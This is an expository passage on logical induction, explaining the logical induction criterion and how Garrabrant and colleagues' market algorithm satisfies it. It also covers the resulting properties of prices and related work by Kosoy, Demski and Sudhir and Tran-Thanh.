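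A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to a given deductive process. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. It may still lose any finite amount to any trader. The criterion could not be stricter, because whenever a market prices a true statement below $1, some simple program buys that statement on that day and nothing else.

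### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

Prices have to depend on the trades, which themselves depend on the prices, and sometimes no prices can satisfy both conditions. Arithmetic can describe any computer program, including the market itself, so there is a statement that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". If the market sets the price at 49 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1, but at 50 cents the statement is false and a share is worth nothing.

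A trader that buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise gains at least 50 cents at any price. For example, it gains 51 cents when the price is 49 cents and 50 cents when the price is 50 cents. A new statement of this kind exists for every day, so the trader could bet on one, wait for it to resolve, and then bet on the next. It would exploit every possible market, so no market could meet the criterion.

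Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring trades to be continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the trade only slightly. Every operation their formulas can use has this property. The closest permitted version of the trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and move steadily from one to the other in between. At exactly 50 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the market can choose that price. The statement is then false but still priced at 50 cents, and the market loses no money because the trader isn't betting.

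A trader can switch from buying to selling within a price range of a thousandth of a cent, but not at a single exact price. In effect, traders can only react to prices with finite precision.

Continuity restrains only traders that react to the price. A trader with enough time could run the market's program, compute today's price in advance, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. A fixed order is continuous, and this trader would also make at least 50 cents each time. The criterion can be met only because its traders have limited time, and the market must take longer than that to compute its prices.

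### Finding prices that leave no profit

With a single statement, the price is easy to find. Suppose one trader's demand at price p is 3(0.8 − p) shares and another's is (0.2 − p). Their total demand is 2.6 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.65. At that price the first trader buys 0.45 shares and the second sells 0.45, so the market maker ends up with no shares and no risk.

The price is again a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, with weights of three quarters and one quarter. The weights here come from how strongly each trader's demand responds to the price, rather than from the traders' wealth as in the Kelly market. The method works equally well for traders whose formulas contain no beliefs, such as one that only compares the price of a statement with that of its double negation.

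If total demand is positive at every price, the market maker sets the price at $1. The traders still buy, but nobody can profit from buying a share at $1. If total demand is negative at every price, the market maker sets the price at zero, and nobody can profit from selling at that price.

With many statements, the demand for each can depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds the number of shares demanded to each statement's price, replaces any result above 1 with 1, and replaces any result below 0 with 0. A list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*. At a fixed point, one of three things is true of each statement:

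- the combined demand for it is zero;
- its price is $1 and the traders are buying;
- its price is zero and the traders are selling.

In none of these cases can the combined trade make money, whichever world is the real one.

A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a fixed point exists. The possible price lists for k statements form a k-dimensional cube, and Brouwer proved that any continuous rule that maps such a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it is. The proof needs trades to be continuous so that this theorem applies.

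The theorem does not give a way to find the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not work. In the example with two traders, a price of 0.5 produces a demand of 0.6 shares, so the rule moves the price to 1. The price then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches 0.65.

The market maker therefore uses brute force, trying every possible list of fractional prices in turn. For each list, it calculates what the combined trade would gain under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements involved. On day n it stops at the first list for which the gain is never more than 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. Such a list must exist, because fractions come arbitrarily close to the fixed point and the gain varies continuously with the prices. With 20 statements, it must check 1,048,576 assignments for each list.

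The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the traders as a group can never be a full dollar ahead. An LMSR market maker's possible loss grows with the number of outcomes, but here $1 is enough to cover infinitely many statements because the market maker has every trader's full demand formula before it sets a price.

This search doesn't use the theorems that the theorem-prover has published, so the market maker checks all assignments, including ones those theorems rule out. The theorems instead affect prices through the limits on what each trader can lose.

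### Budgets

The market maker's guarantee covers only the traders' combined gains. If one trader gains $1 every day and another loses $1 every day, the group breaks even and the guarantee holds, but the first trader is exploiting the market. To prevent this, the algorithm has to limit how much the second trader can lose.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Each day, it values the trader's holdings in every plausible world. If on any earlier day the trader was down by b dollars or more in a world that was plausible then, the trader makes no further trades. Otherwise, the algorithm compares how much today's trade could lose in each plausible world with how much of the budget would be left there. If the loss would exceed the remaining budget in any of these worlds, the algorithm shrinks the whole trade until it fits the budget in all of them.

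Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and is down $6 in some plausible world. Today's trade would lose another $8 there, and only $4 is left, so the algorithm cuts the trade in half. At worst the trader is then down exactly $10, and the algorithm bars it from trading from the next day. The amount a trade could lose depends on today's prices, so the scaling factor is a formula in those prices. The formula uses only the permitted operations, which keeps the trade continuous.

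The rule does not affect a trader that would never have lost b dollars anyway. So any trader with bounded losses is unaffected if its budget is large enough.

The budgets also make prices respond to proven theorems. Suppose the theorem-prover has published "1 + 1 = 2" but the price is still 50 cents. A trader that sells one share a day loses 50 cents on each share in every plausible world, so with a budget of $1 it can sell only twice. A trader that buys these shares cannot lose money in any plausible world, so its budget never restricts it. As sellers drop out and buyers remain, the price at which their demands balance rises towards $1.

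### Pooling the traders

The algorithm also needs a list that contains every efficient trader and nothing else. No procedure can determine in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial gives for n. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the pair makes no trade that day. Every pair therefore acts as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in at least one pair.

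The algorithm can't determine in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so it makes infinitely many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It weights the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, and the sum of all these weighted trades is the *pooled trader*. The table shows the weights for the first three traders and budgets. The last column gives the most that all copies of a trader can lose together, including copies with budgets larger than those shown.

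| | Budget $1 | Budget $2 | Budget $3 | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | $1.00 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | $0.50 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | $0.25 |

The losses in the last column keep halving, so the whole infinite pool can lose at most $2.

The algorithm needs only a finite calculation to combine the traders' trades each day. On day n, it includes only the first n traders. Each has infinitely many copies with different budgets, but a trader can lose only a limited amount over a finite number of days, and the algorithm can calculate an upper bound on that loss. All copies of a trader with budgets above the bound trade identically, so the algorithm treats them as a single copy with their combined weight.

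A trader that could exploit the market can still do so if it joins late, because the trades it misses could have changed its net worth by only a finite amount. Trader 1,000, for example, misses the first 999 days of trading.

These weights never change, unlike the shares of wealth in a Kelly market. A trader that predicts well gains influence because its rivals run out of money and its winnings let it make larger bets. Some programs on the list raise their bets as they win, as a Kelly bettor does, and others never do.

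### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Each day, the complete algorithm updates the list of published theorems, adds a trader to the pool, applies the budgets and weights, and uses the market maker to search for prices. A proof by contradiction shows that the result is a logical inductor.

If trader k exploits the prices, its losses are bounded, even if we count only from day k, when it joins. Some whole number b is therefore larger than the most it could lose. The copy of trader k with budget b never reaches its limit, so from day k on it makes the same trades as trader k, and its possible gains are unlimited.

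Now suppose this copy is G dollars ahead in some plausible world. Its contribution to the pool is G × 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, and all the other copies together have lost at most $2. So the pool is ahead by at least G × 2<sup>−k−b</sup> − 2 dollars. But the market maker has kept the pool less than $1 ahead in every world. It follows that

G < 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup>.

The copy's gains are therefore limited after all, which contradicts the assumption that trader k exploits the prices.

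The regret bound for the Kelly market rests on the same idea, that no trader can end up with more than all the money.

The inequality also shows how much the market might lose to a trader before prices adjust to that trader's strategy. Trader 10 with a budget of $5 can gain at most $98,304. For trader 100 with a budget of $10, the limit is about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> dollars. The criterion requires only that these limits be finite, but the second is too large to give any useful assurance about a particular day.

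The argument does not depend on polynomial time in particular. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The proof works for any class of continuous traders that a computer can list and run. This requirement rules out the class of all computable traders, as it did for Solomonoff's method.

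### From prices back to traders

The algorithm starts with traders and produces prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Conversely, any prices that meet the criterion, however they were calculated, balance purchases and sales in some market that contains all the efficient traders.

The proof adds one more trader, M, which always does the opposite of what the others do in total. If the others buy five shares between them, M sells five, so the trades cancel. This alone proves nothing, because M could do it at any prices, even if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. The proof therefore gives M a budget. M loses exactly what the others gain. If a trader exploits the prices, M eventually runs out of money and can no longer balance the market. If no trader exploits them, each trader's gains are limited, and a large enough budget lets M continue forever.

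With infinitely many traders, the proof must also rule out infinite total losses for M. Each trader's possible gains are bounded, but the bounds could grow along the list faster than the weights shrink. The losses stay finite if each trader's weight is small enough to offset its bound. Such weights always exist, but they depend on the prices and may not be computable.

The converse is that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market of budgeted traders. It resembles the theorems in economics that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if they were maximising a utility function. Like those theorems, it describes behaviour and not the mechanism that produces it, so a logical inductor could work without simulating any traders.

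The converse also doesn't explain why the prices are what they are. If M cancels the other trades at every possible price, then every price balances the market, so balance alone doesn't determine the original prices. We can fix this by having M also demand a number of shares equal to the original price minus the current one, which is zero only at the original price. But M can do this only if it already has the original prices built in. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has no such trader, and its market maker finds the prices by searching.

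### Predicting part of a pattern

The same method works outside logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) applies it to predicting a sequence of observations when only some features of the sequence may be predictable. In the main example, the observations are pairs of bits, and the second bit of each pair always equals the first. The first bits can come from any source, even an opponent who sees the forecasts and chooses each bit to make them wrong. A good forecaster should still learn that the second bit will match the first.

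The regret bound for Solomonoff's universal mixture does not guarantee this, because it limits only the total loss. One predictor in the mixture gives even odds for every first bit and assigns probability 1 to every copy. If the mixture does better than even odds on the first bits, it can lose those gains on the copies without violating the bound.

Kosoy defines an *incomplete model* as a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences that contains every average of its members. The model in the example is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is a copy with probability 1. In another model, each observation has three possible values, and each value has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This model fits any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

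The main theorem is that any list of incomplete models, finite or infinite, has a single forecaster that works for the whole list. If the true distribution belongs to one of the models, with probability 1 the forecasts come ever closer to agreeing with that model. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the second bit of the next pair will be a copy approaches 1, and so does its probability of a copy in the pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

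The forecaster acts as the market, and the traders are called gamblers. Each forecast is a probability distribution over infinite sequences, so it always obeys the axioms of probability, while the prices of a logical inductor obey them only in the limit. A gambler chooses a payoff for every sequence and pays the expected payoff under the forecast in advance. Kosoy uses a more general fixed-point theorem to show that for any continuous bet, some forecast puts all its probability on the sequences where the bet pays most. The gambler then pays the highest possible payoff, so the bet can't make a profit.

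Budgets and weights extend this from one gambler to infinitely many, as before. Kosoy weights gambler k by 1/k² and budget b by 1/b³, which limits the pool's total loss to π<sup>4</sup>/36, or about $2.71. The hundredth gambler's weight is 1/10,000 before the budget factor, whereas with powers of two it would be below 10<sup>−30</sup>. The proof works with any positive weights that keep the total possible loss finite.

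The remaining step is to find gamblers that force the forecasts towards each model. If a forecast does not fit a model, a geometric argument shows that some bet has an expected value above its price under every distribution in the model. For example, if the forecaster gives only a 70% chance that the next bit will be a copy, a gambler can pay 70 cents for a share that is certain to pay $1 if the model is right. In general such bets are profitable only on average, so the gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before making another. If the forecasts kept failing to fit a true model, this gambler would become infinitely rich at limited risk. The forecaster prevents this, so its forecasts must converge to the model.

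Kosoy notes that if only the next observation matters, the copying example is a case of "sleeping experts" in online learning. These experts make forecasts only at certain times, like traders that skip some rounds in a Kelly market. Incomplete models can also leave part of an observation unpredicted. For example, one might predict that the next number will be odd without giving probabilities for the different odd numbers.

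The theorem achieves this generality by ignoring computation. It proves that the forecaster exists but doesn't provide a program for it. Kosoy also credits defensive forecasting with a similar idea in a simpler setting, where each forecast is a single probability for the next bit.

### A market that consults an oracle

Another variant replaces the market maker's search with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random when the probability is exactly p. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which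 is consistent with a random answer. Randomness makes a consistent answer possible here, as continuity does in the original algorithm. A *bounded* reflective oracle handles only programs that finish within a given time limit.

In this version, the market is a random process that outputs a possible world as a string of bits, and the price of a statement is the probability that it is true in that world. Each day, the market picks a random program and a random budget, which is b dollars with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>. The program can use the oracle to examine the market's probabilities. It then returns a condition, such as "bit 7 is 1 or bit 9 is 0", and the market draws a world from its own distribution, restricted to worlds that meet the condition. If the program might exceed its budget, the market draws from its distribution without any restriction.

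The definition is circular because the market draws from its own distribution, but the oracle's answers make the definition consistent. The market also picks a world completely at random a small and shrinking fraction of the time, so no world has a probability of zero.

Returning a condition is equivalent to spending $1 on shares in it. If the market's probability for the condition is 0.4, the program gets 2.5 shares, which are worth $2.50 if the condition holds and nothing if it doesn't. More generally, a program can spread its dollar over many worlds. If the program gave the real world probability T and the market gave it probability P, the program gets back T/P dollars. A Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the same factor, and as in a market of Kelly bettors, the market's probabilities are a weighted average of the traders'.

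But each program stakes $1 a day regardless of its wealth, so it has no incentive to report its true beliefs. It would make the largest expected profit by putting the whole dollar on whatever the market underprices most. The market's probabilities still move in the right direction, but a single program's bets don't reliably show what it believes.

No trader that keeps within the time limit can exploit this market. It is less certain that the market shares every other property of logical inductors, because an ordinary trade can be converted into this form only if its worst-case loss in a day is at most $1. Almost all of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs meet this condition, and the existence of suitable substitutes for the rest is a conjecture. The construction also moves the hard computation of the original search into the oracle rather than avoiding it. The oracle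 has to work out, for instance, whether any world satisfies a complicated condition.

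## What prices learn when no efficient trader can exploit them

A logical inductor is defined only in terms of betting, but the definition limits what its prices can be. Garrabrant and colleagues derive these limits by supposing that the prices have some lasting flaw, then describing an efficiently computable trader that would exploit it. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices can't have the flaw. The traders are often very simple, because each needs to profit from only one kind of mistake.

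### A price that never settles

Suppose the price of a statement falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, making at least 20 cents per share. The continuity rule forbids this plan because it jumps from doing nothing to buying at one exact price. The plan also puts no limit on risk. The price might stay low long enough for the trader to buy 10 shares before selling any, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. Each batch would make a profit, but the possible loss before each sale would keep growing, so the trader would not meet the definition of exploitation.

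Garrabrant and colleagues fix both problems with a trader that never holds more than one share. It does nothing when the price is between 45 and 55 cents. As the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, it buys a growing fraction of the amount it needs to reach one share. For example, at 42.5 cents a trader with 0.2 of a share buys half of the remaining 0.8. At 40 cents or less, it buys the whole remainder. It sells in the same gradual way as the price rises from 55 to 60 cents, and sells everything at 60 cents or more.

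This trader buys at least 5 cents below 50 cents and sells at least 5 cents above it. If its purchases and sales add up to V shares, its cash is at least 0.05V − 0.50 dollars. Any fraction of a share it still holds is worth zero or more, so it can never lose more than 50 cents. The price keeps returning to both levels, so the trader keeps filling and emptying its holding. After 1,000 full rounds it is at least $99.50 ahead in every plausible world, and its gains grow without limit.

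The same argument works for any two levels, so the price of every statement converges. The proof does not determine what the limit is or how soon the price gets close to it.

### Believing theorems before they are proved

The *provability induction* theorem guarantees that a logical inductor's prices will be ahead of the proofs. This is stronger than being right in the limit about provable statements, which is easy. A reasoner could do that by pricing every statement at zero and raising it to $1 when the theorem-prover publishes it, but its prices would never be ahead of the proofs.

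The theorem covers any list of provable statements that an efficient program can write out. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, or $0 if the statements are all disprovable. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take an enormous amount of time. The theorem still covers these claims because they are quick to write down.

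The trader used in the proof picks a margin, say 5 cents. It waits for a day when that day's statement costs less than 95 cents, buys one share, and holds it until the statement is proved and the share is worth $1. Then it repeats the process. It never has more than $1 at risk and makes at least 5 cents per purchase, so if the prices fell below 95 cents infinitely often, it would exploit the market.

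An efficient trader may not have time to check whether the published theorems already settle a statement. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader run the check for a limited number of steps each day and treat the statement as open until a check finishes. The trader may detect a proof long after it is published, but it never treats an open statement as settled.

These waits can be very long. Suppose the nth statement takes 10<sup>n</sup> days to prove. If the trader buys the sixth statement, it waits until day 1,000,000 for its first 5 cents, and its next purchase will take more than 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> days to pay off. The definition of exploitation sets no limit on how long the gains take, so the theorem still holds, but this proof gives no useful estimate of when prices become accurate.

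Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After verifying enough claims, Hardy starts to trust new ones that he cannot yet verify.

This is called learning *in a timely manner*, which means that for any margin of error, there is some day N after which the price of the nth statement on day n is always within that margin of the right value. The definition sets no limit on how large N can be. Pairing the nth statement with the nth day is arbitrary. An efficient program can also skip ahead in the list, so the market must eventually price statement n² correctly on day n as well. If, for every large enough n, the price of the nth statement will reach 70 cents on day n or later, then for large n it is already close to 70 cents or higher on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy early and sell at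 the later price.

### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not help with a list in which some statements are true and others false. An example is the list of claims, one for each n, that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. A sensible reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each claim a probability of about 10%.

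The formal version defines "can't predict" using selection rules. A selection rule gives each statement in a list a weight between 0 and 1, and the weight of the nth statement may depend continuously on prices up to day n. An efficient program must be able to write the rule out. The total weight must be infinite, so that a rule can't pick just a few lucky cases. A list of statements, each provable or disprovable, is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true statements approaches p under every such rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n then approaches p.

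Suppose the price of the digit claims kept falling below 9 cents. A trader could buy whenever this happened, holding at most one unsettled share in total. Its choice of which claims to buy is a selection rule, so in the long run about 10% of its shares pay $1. It pays less than 9 cents for shares that return 10 cents on average, so it exploits the market. Provability induction is the special case in which every statement is true, so the frequency is 1 under any selection rule.

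The conclusion about pi holds only if no efficient rule can find a pattern in these digits. The 10-cent price is also temporary. Each claim's price eventually moves to $0 or $1 as the market gets the resources to settle the claim.

Prices also come to reflect logical relations among statements before anyone can tell which statements are true. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices on day n of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1 once n is large. Otherwise a trader could run a Dutch book against them. The same holds for any linear relation that an efficient program can list. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even while they don't yet distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

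### Coherence and doubt in the limit

The prices may violate the axioms of probability on any particular day, but the limiting prices satisfy them. In the limit, every provable statement has a price of $1 and every disprovable statement has a price of $0. If the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. Suppose instead that "A or B" stayed at 50 cents while A and B stayed at 30 cents each. A trader could then gain 10 cents by buying one share of "A or B" and selling one share each of A and B. Once the theorem-prover has published that A and B exclude each other, the later payments cancel in every plausible world, so the trader could repeat this every day.

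By Gaifman's theorem, such prices amount to a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. In the limit, the prices are therefore logically omniscient, which the criterion was meant to avoid, but they don't have to be on any finite day.

The limiting price of a statement is also above zero if the axioms do not disprove it, and below $1 if they do not prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism*. The trader that keeps the price above zero starts with $1 and spends up to 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for at most $1. The theorem-prover never rules the statement out, so on every day there is a plausible world in which each of those shares is worth $1.

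The limiting price of a statement is also at least C × 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the statement and C is a constant for the whole market. A stronger theorem covers infinite lists of axioms, such as those of set theory. For any consistent list that a computer can generate, a logical inductor's limiting price for "the first n axioms are all true" stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is. If the market instead gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the chance that the first 100 all hold would be below 10<sup>−30</sup>, and the chance for an infinite list would be zero.

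These limiting prices can also predict ordinary observations. If the language includes a series of symbols that the axioms do not mention, the symbols can stand for successive bits of a data stream. The limiting price of "the first five bits are 01101" is then a forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such forecasts *dominate* the universal semimeasure, which is the form of Solomonoff's mixture that includes programs that may run forever. That is, the limiting price of any string of bits is at least a fixed constant C times the mixture's probability for it. The log loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds the mixture's by at most ln(1/C), however long the string is.

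The reverse is false, so the limiting prices are strictly better in this sense. They give a positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of settling every statement of arithmetic. If the semimeasure did too, a computer using random bits would have some chance of generating consistent answers to every arithmetical question, which is known to be impossible. This advantage exists only in the limit, and no computer can calculate the limiting prices, which the market only approximates.

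A market incorporates observations through conditional prices, where the price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. The definition caps this ratio at 100% because an early market can misprice sentences badly, for example by pricing "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which gives 1,200%. Even so, the conditional prices of a logical inductor are themselves a logical inductor for the axioms with B added.

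### Trust in later prices

A market whose statements can describe computer programs can also price claims about its own future prices. This requires an expected value for an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, the expected value is the average of the prices of the n claims "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/n", and so on. If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, the expected value is 0.6.

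Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches the market's expected value for that statement's price on a later day, such as day n² or day 2<sup>n</sup>. To see why this is plausible, suppose a share costs 40 cents today, but the market's expected value for its later price is 60 cents. A trader could buy the share for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever the share costs on the later day. On that day, the trader could sell the share for exactly the amount it owes and keep the 20-cent difference. So eventually, the market's expected values for later prices can't stay systematically above or below its current prices.

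A claim's price today, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents, even if its current unconditional price is low. This form of trust in later prices holds with an error that shrinks as n grows.

Statements like "my price on day 2<sup>n</sup> will be below 50 cents" have to be an exception. This statement is false if the later price is 50 cents or more, so deferring to that price would be a mistake. The theorem allows for this by blurring the threshold, so that a later price just above it counts only partly. The market's conditional price is close to zero given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50 cents given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

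The market handles statements about their own current prices in a similar way. One example is "my price today is below 80 cents", with a new version each day. Its price approaches 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can do better than treat the statement as 80% likely.

### A universal claim and its instances

If the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then in a market for those axioms, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. A reasoner who trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would also believe these statements, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories in a timely manner, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

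The price of each instance approaches $1, but the universal claim, that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, has a limiting price below $1. This follows from non-dogmatism, because Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove the claim. The axioms allow worlds with "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary number, and one of these could encode a proof of a contradiction. The theorem-prover never publishes anything that rules such worlds out.

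This conflicts with a natural requirement that Gaifman proposed in 1964, that belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances confirmed. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that a computable method that meets this requirement, along with some plausible coherence conditions, will assign low probabilities to some true claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released their theorem in *New report* (2014). A Π<sub>1</sub> claim has the form "every x passes this test", where a computer can run the test on any given x. An example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π<sub>2</sub> claim has the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test", such as "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes". If the method's probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π<sub>1</sub> claim and satisfy the coherence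 conditions, they also converge to arbitrarily low values on some short, true Π<sub>2</sub> claims.

For any percentage above zero, some true Π<sub>2</sub> claim has a limiting probability below it. The negation of a Π<sub>2</sub> claim has the form "there is an x such that every y fails the test". If the negation is true, some particular x makes it true, and the claim about that x is a true Π<sub>1</sub> claim, which has a limiting probability of 100%. By coherence, the negation does too. Now suppose that every true Π<sub>2</sub> claim had a limiting probability of at least 1%. The negation of a true claim would then have a limiting probability of at most 99%, and the negation of a false one would have a limiting probability of 100%. A program could use the probabilities to make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every Π<sub>2</sub> claim. Computability theory rules out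 such a program. The same argument works for any other percentage above zero.

No computable method can have every desirable property. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a method that a computer can approximate, that is non-dogmatic, and that is coherent even in a weak sense cannot meet Gaifman's requirement. Logical inductors have these three properties, so they do not meet it.

The sacrifice is limited, because the price of any universal claim that the axioms prove still goes to $1, and only claims that the axioms leave open stay in doubt. This doubt is useful because it lets the market incorporate any new axiom consistent with the old ones. Someone who is sure that the ordinary numbers are the only ones will still think the market leaves too much in doubt. Stronger axioms would settle the consistency of the old ones, but would leave other universal claims open, including their own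 consistency.

### What the trading rules assume

Some of these results depend more on the market's rules than others do. Plausible worlds follow classical logic, so exactly one of a statement and its negation pays $1. Given that rule, we should expect the two prices to come to add up to $1. Demski argues that logical induction is not evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because the set-up assumes both. An earlier draft of the theory made the assumption more visible by letting traders exchange one share of a statement plus one share of its negation for $1. With prices of 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20 cents.

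Sam Eisenstat has privately formulated a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "S or not S" as a general law. In his version, the prices of a statement and its negation need not add up to $1. Conditioning on "S or not S" recovers the classical probabilities.

Demski's *Market Logic II* examines what logic appears if the market starts with none. It describes goods that cost between zero and $1 and need never turn out true or false. The negation of a good G is a contract worth $1 minus the price of G. "G or H" pays whichever of the two is worth more, and "G and H" pays whichever is worth less. If G costs 30 cents, then "not G" is worth 70 cents and so is "G or not G", which in classical logic would be worth $1. Double negation still cancels, unlike in intuitionistic logic. A second kind of "or" pays the sum of the two prices, up to $1. It makes "G or not G" worth $1,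 but it also makes "G or G" worth 60 cents instead of 30.

Demski suggests reading this as a logic of vagueness, but presents the idea as a sketch rather than a finished theory. A price of 30 cents is then more like a degree of truth, whereas in a logical inductor it is a forecast about a statement that is either true or false. The sketch does show that the classical rules return when every share pays exactly zero or $1. So the objection is strongest for vague claims and claims that nothing will ever settle, and weak for claims about the output of a program that is sure to finish.

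Much of the theory does not depend on this assumption alone. The market's rules contain nothing about numbers or the words "every" and "some". The market receives only messages such as "statement 92305 or statement 19666 is true" from the theorem-prover. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that accurate prices for arithmetic statements emerge from such messages before the proofs arrive.

### Bets on claims that nothing will settle

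Ordinary prediction markets can handle "Bob will die", because someone will see it happen if it is true. They can also handle "Bob is immortal" with a share that pays $1 at once, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But many claims can't be confirmed by observation if true or refuted by it if false, including most that combine "every" with "some". Checking these claims on larger and larger finite samples doesn't work either. For example, "there is a largest number" is false, but it would pass every check because every finite list of numbers has a largest member.

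Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose treating the share as a position in a game. The holder of a share in "some x passes the test" may exchange it for a share in "one of these x's passes", choosing any finite set of x's. The holder of a share in "every x passes the test" must accept an exchange for a share in "all of these x's pass", where the opponent chooses the finite set. The exchanges continue until the remaining claim can be checked directly. For example, if the claim is "for every number there is a larger prime", the opponent might name 1,000 and the holder might answer 1,009. The share then pays $1 because 1,009 is a prime above 1,000.

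The traders are again efficient programs, each with its own money, and each also needs a strategy for playing the game. The market sets the price of a claim so that traders buy as many shares in it as in its negation. It then plays the two sides' strategies against each other, so it loses exactly as often as it wins and no trader can exploit it. Each trader states its demand for one claim at a time, and finding the price is much easier than the search a logical inductor needs.

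Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price converges. A claim's limiting price is $1 if some computer program can win the game for the claim against every computable opponent, and zero if some program can always win against the claim. These results concern only the limit and include no counterpart to timely learning.

The theorems also leave out many claims, because a true claim may have no computable winning strategy. For example, it is trivially true that every program has a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will never stop. To defend this claim, the holder must name such a number for any program the opponent picks. No computer can always do that, because it would solve the halting problem. The theorems therefore do not guarantee any particular price for the claim, whereas a logical inductor takes its price to $1 because the axioms prove it.

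Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose their market partly to address what they see as faults in logical induction. One complaint is that it ignores the structure of "every" and "some", so it does not connect the price of "some x passes" with the prices of its instances. This is only partly fair. Since "7 passes" implies "some x passes", limit coherence already requires the second to be priced at least as high as the first. But logical induction does not guarantee that the price of "some x passes" is no higher than its instances justify, and neither does their own market.

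Their other main complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a logical inductor takes its theorem-prover's axioms for granted, whereas a good account of mathematical belief should explain why anyone trusts those axioms. Ideally, they write, the explanation would be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. Logical induction partly answers this complaint, since a market for arithmetic comes to trust any finite stretch of proofs from a stronger consistent theory, such as set theory. But a logical inductor cannot reject a theorem that its theorem-prover has published.

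### The criterion as a norm for limited reasoners

A philosopher might still ask whether limited reasoners ought to meet the criterion, or whether it only describes one interesting way to think. One objection is that no one's beliefs on a given day can violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero for the first billion days, and it would still meet the criterion. Since people live for finitely many days, no one could ever violate it.

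The best defence of the criterion is that it evaluates methods rather than single beliefs. A rule that forbade every loss would again require omniscience, and only a persistent fault can show that a method is bad. This explains why the standard has to allow losses on individual days, but not why it should be equally lenient about losses throughout the first billion days.

Another worry is that the criterion refers to one particular theorem-prover. A designer who knew in advance what that theorem-prover would output could build the right prices into the market, which would then satisfy the criterion without learning anything. The natural fix is to require a single procedure that satisfies the criterion for any theorem-prover, as the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does.

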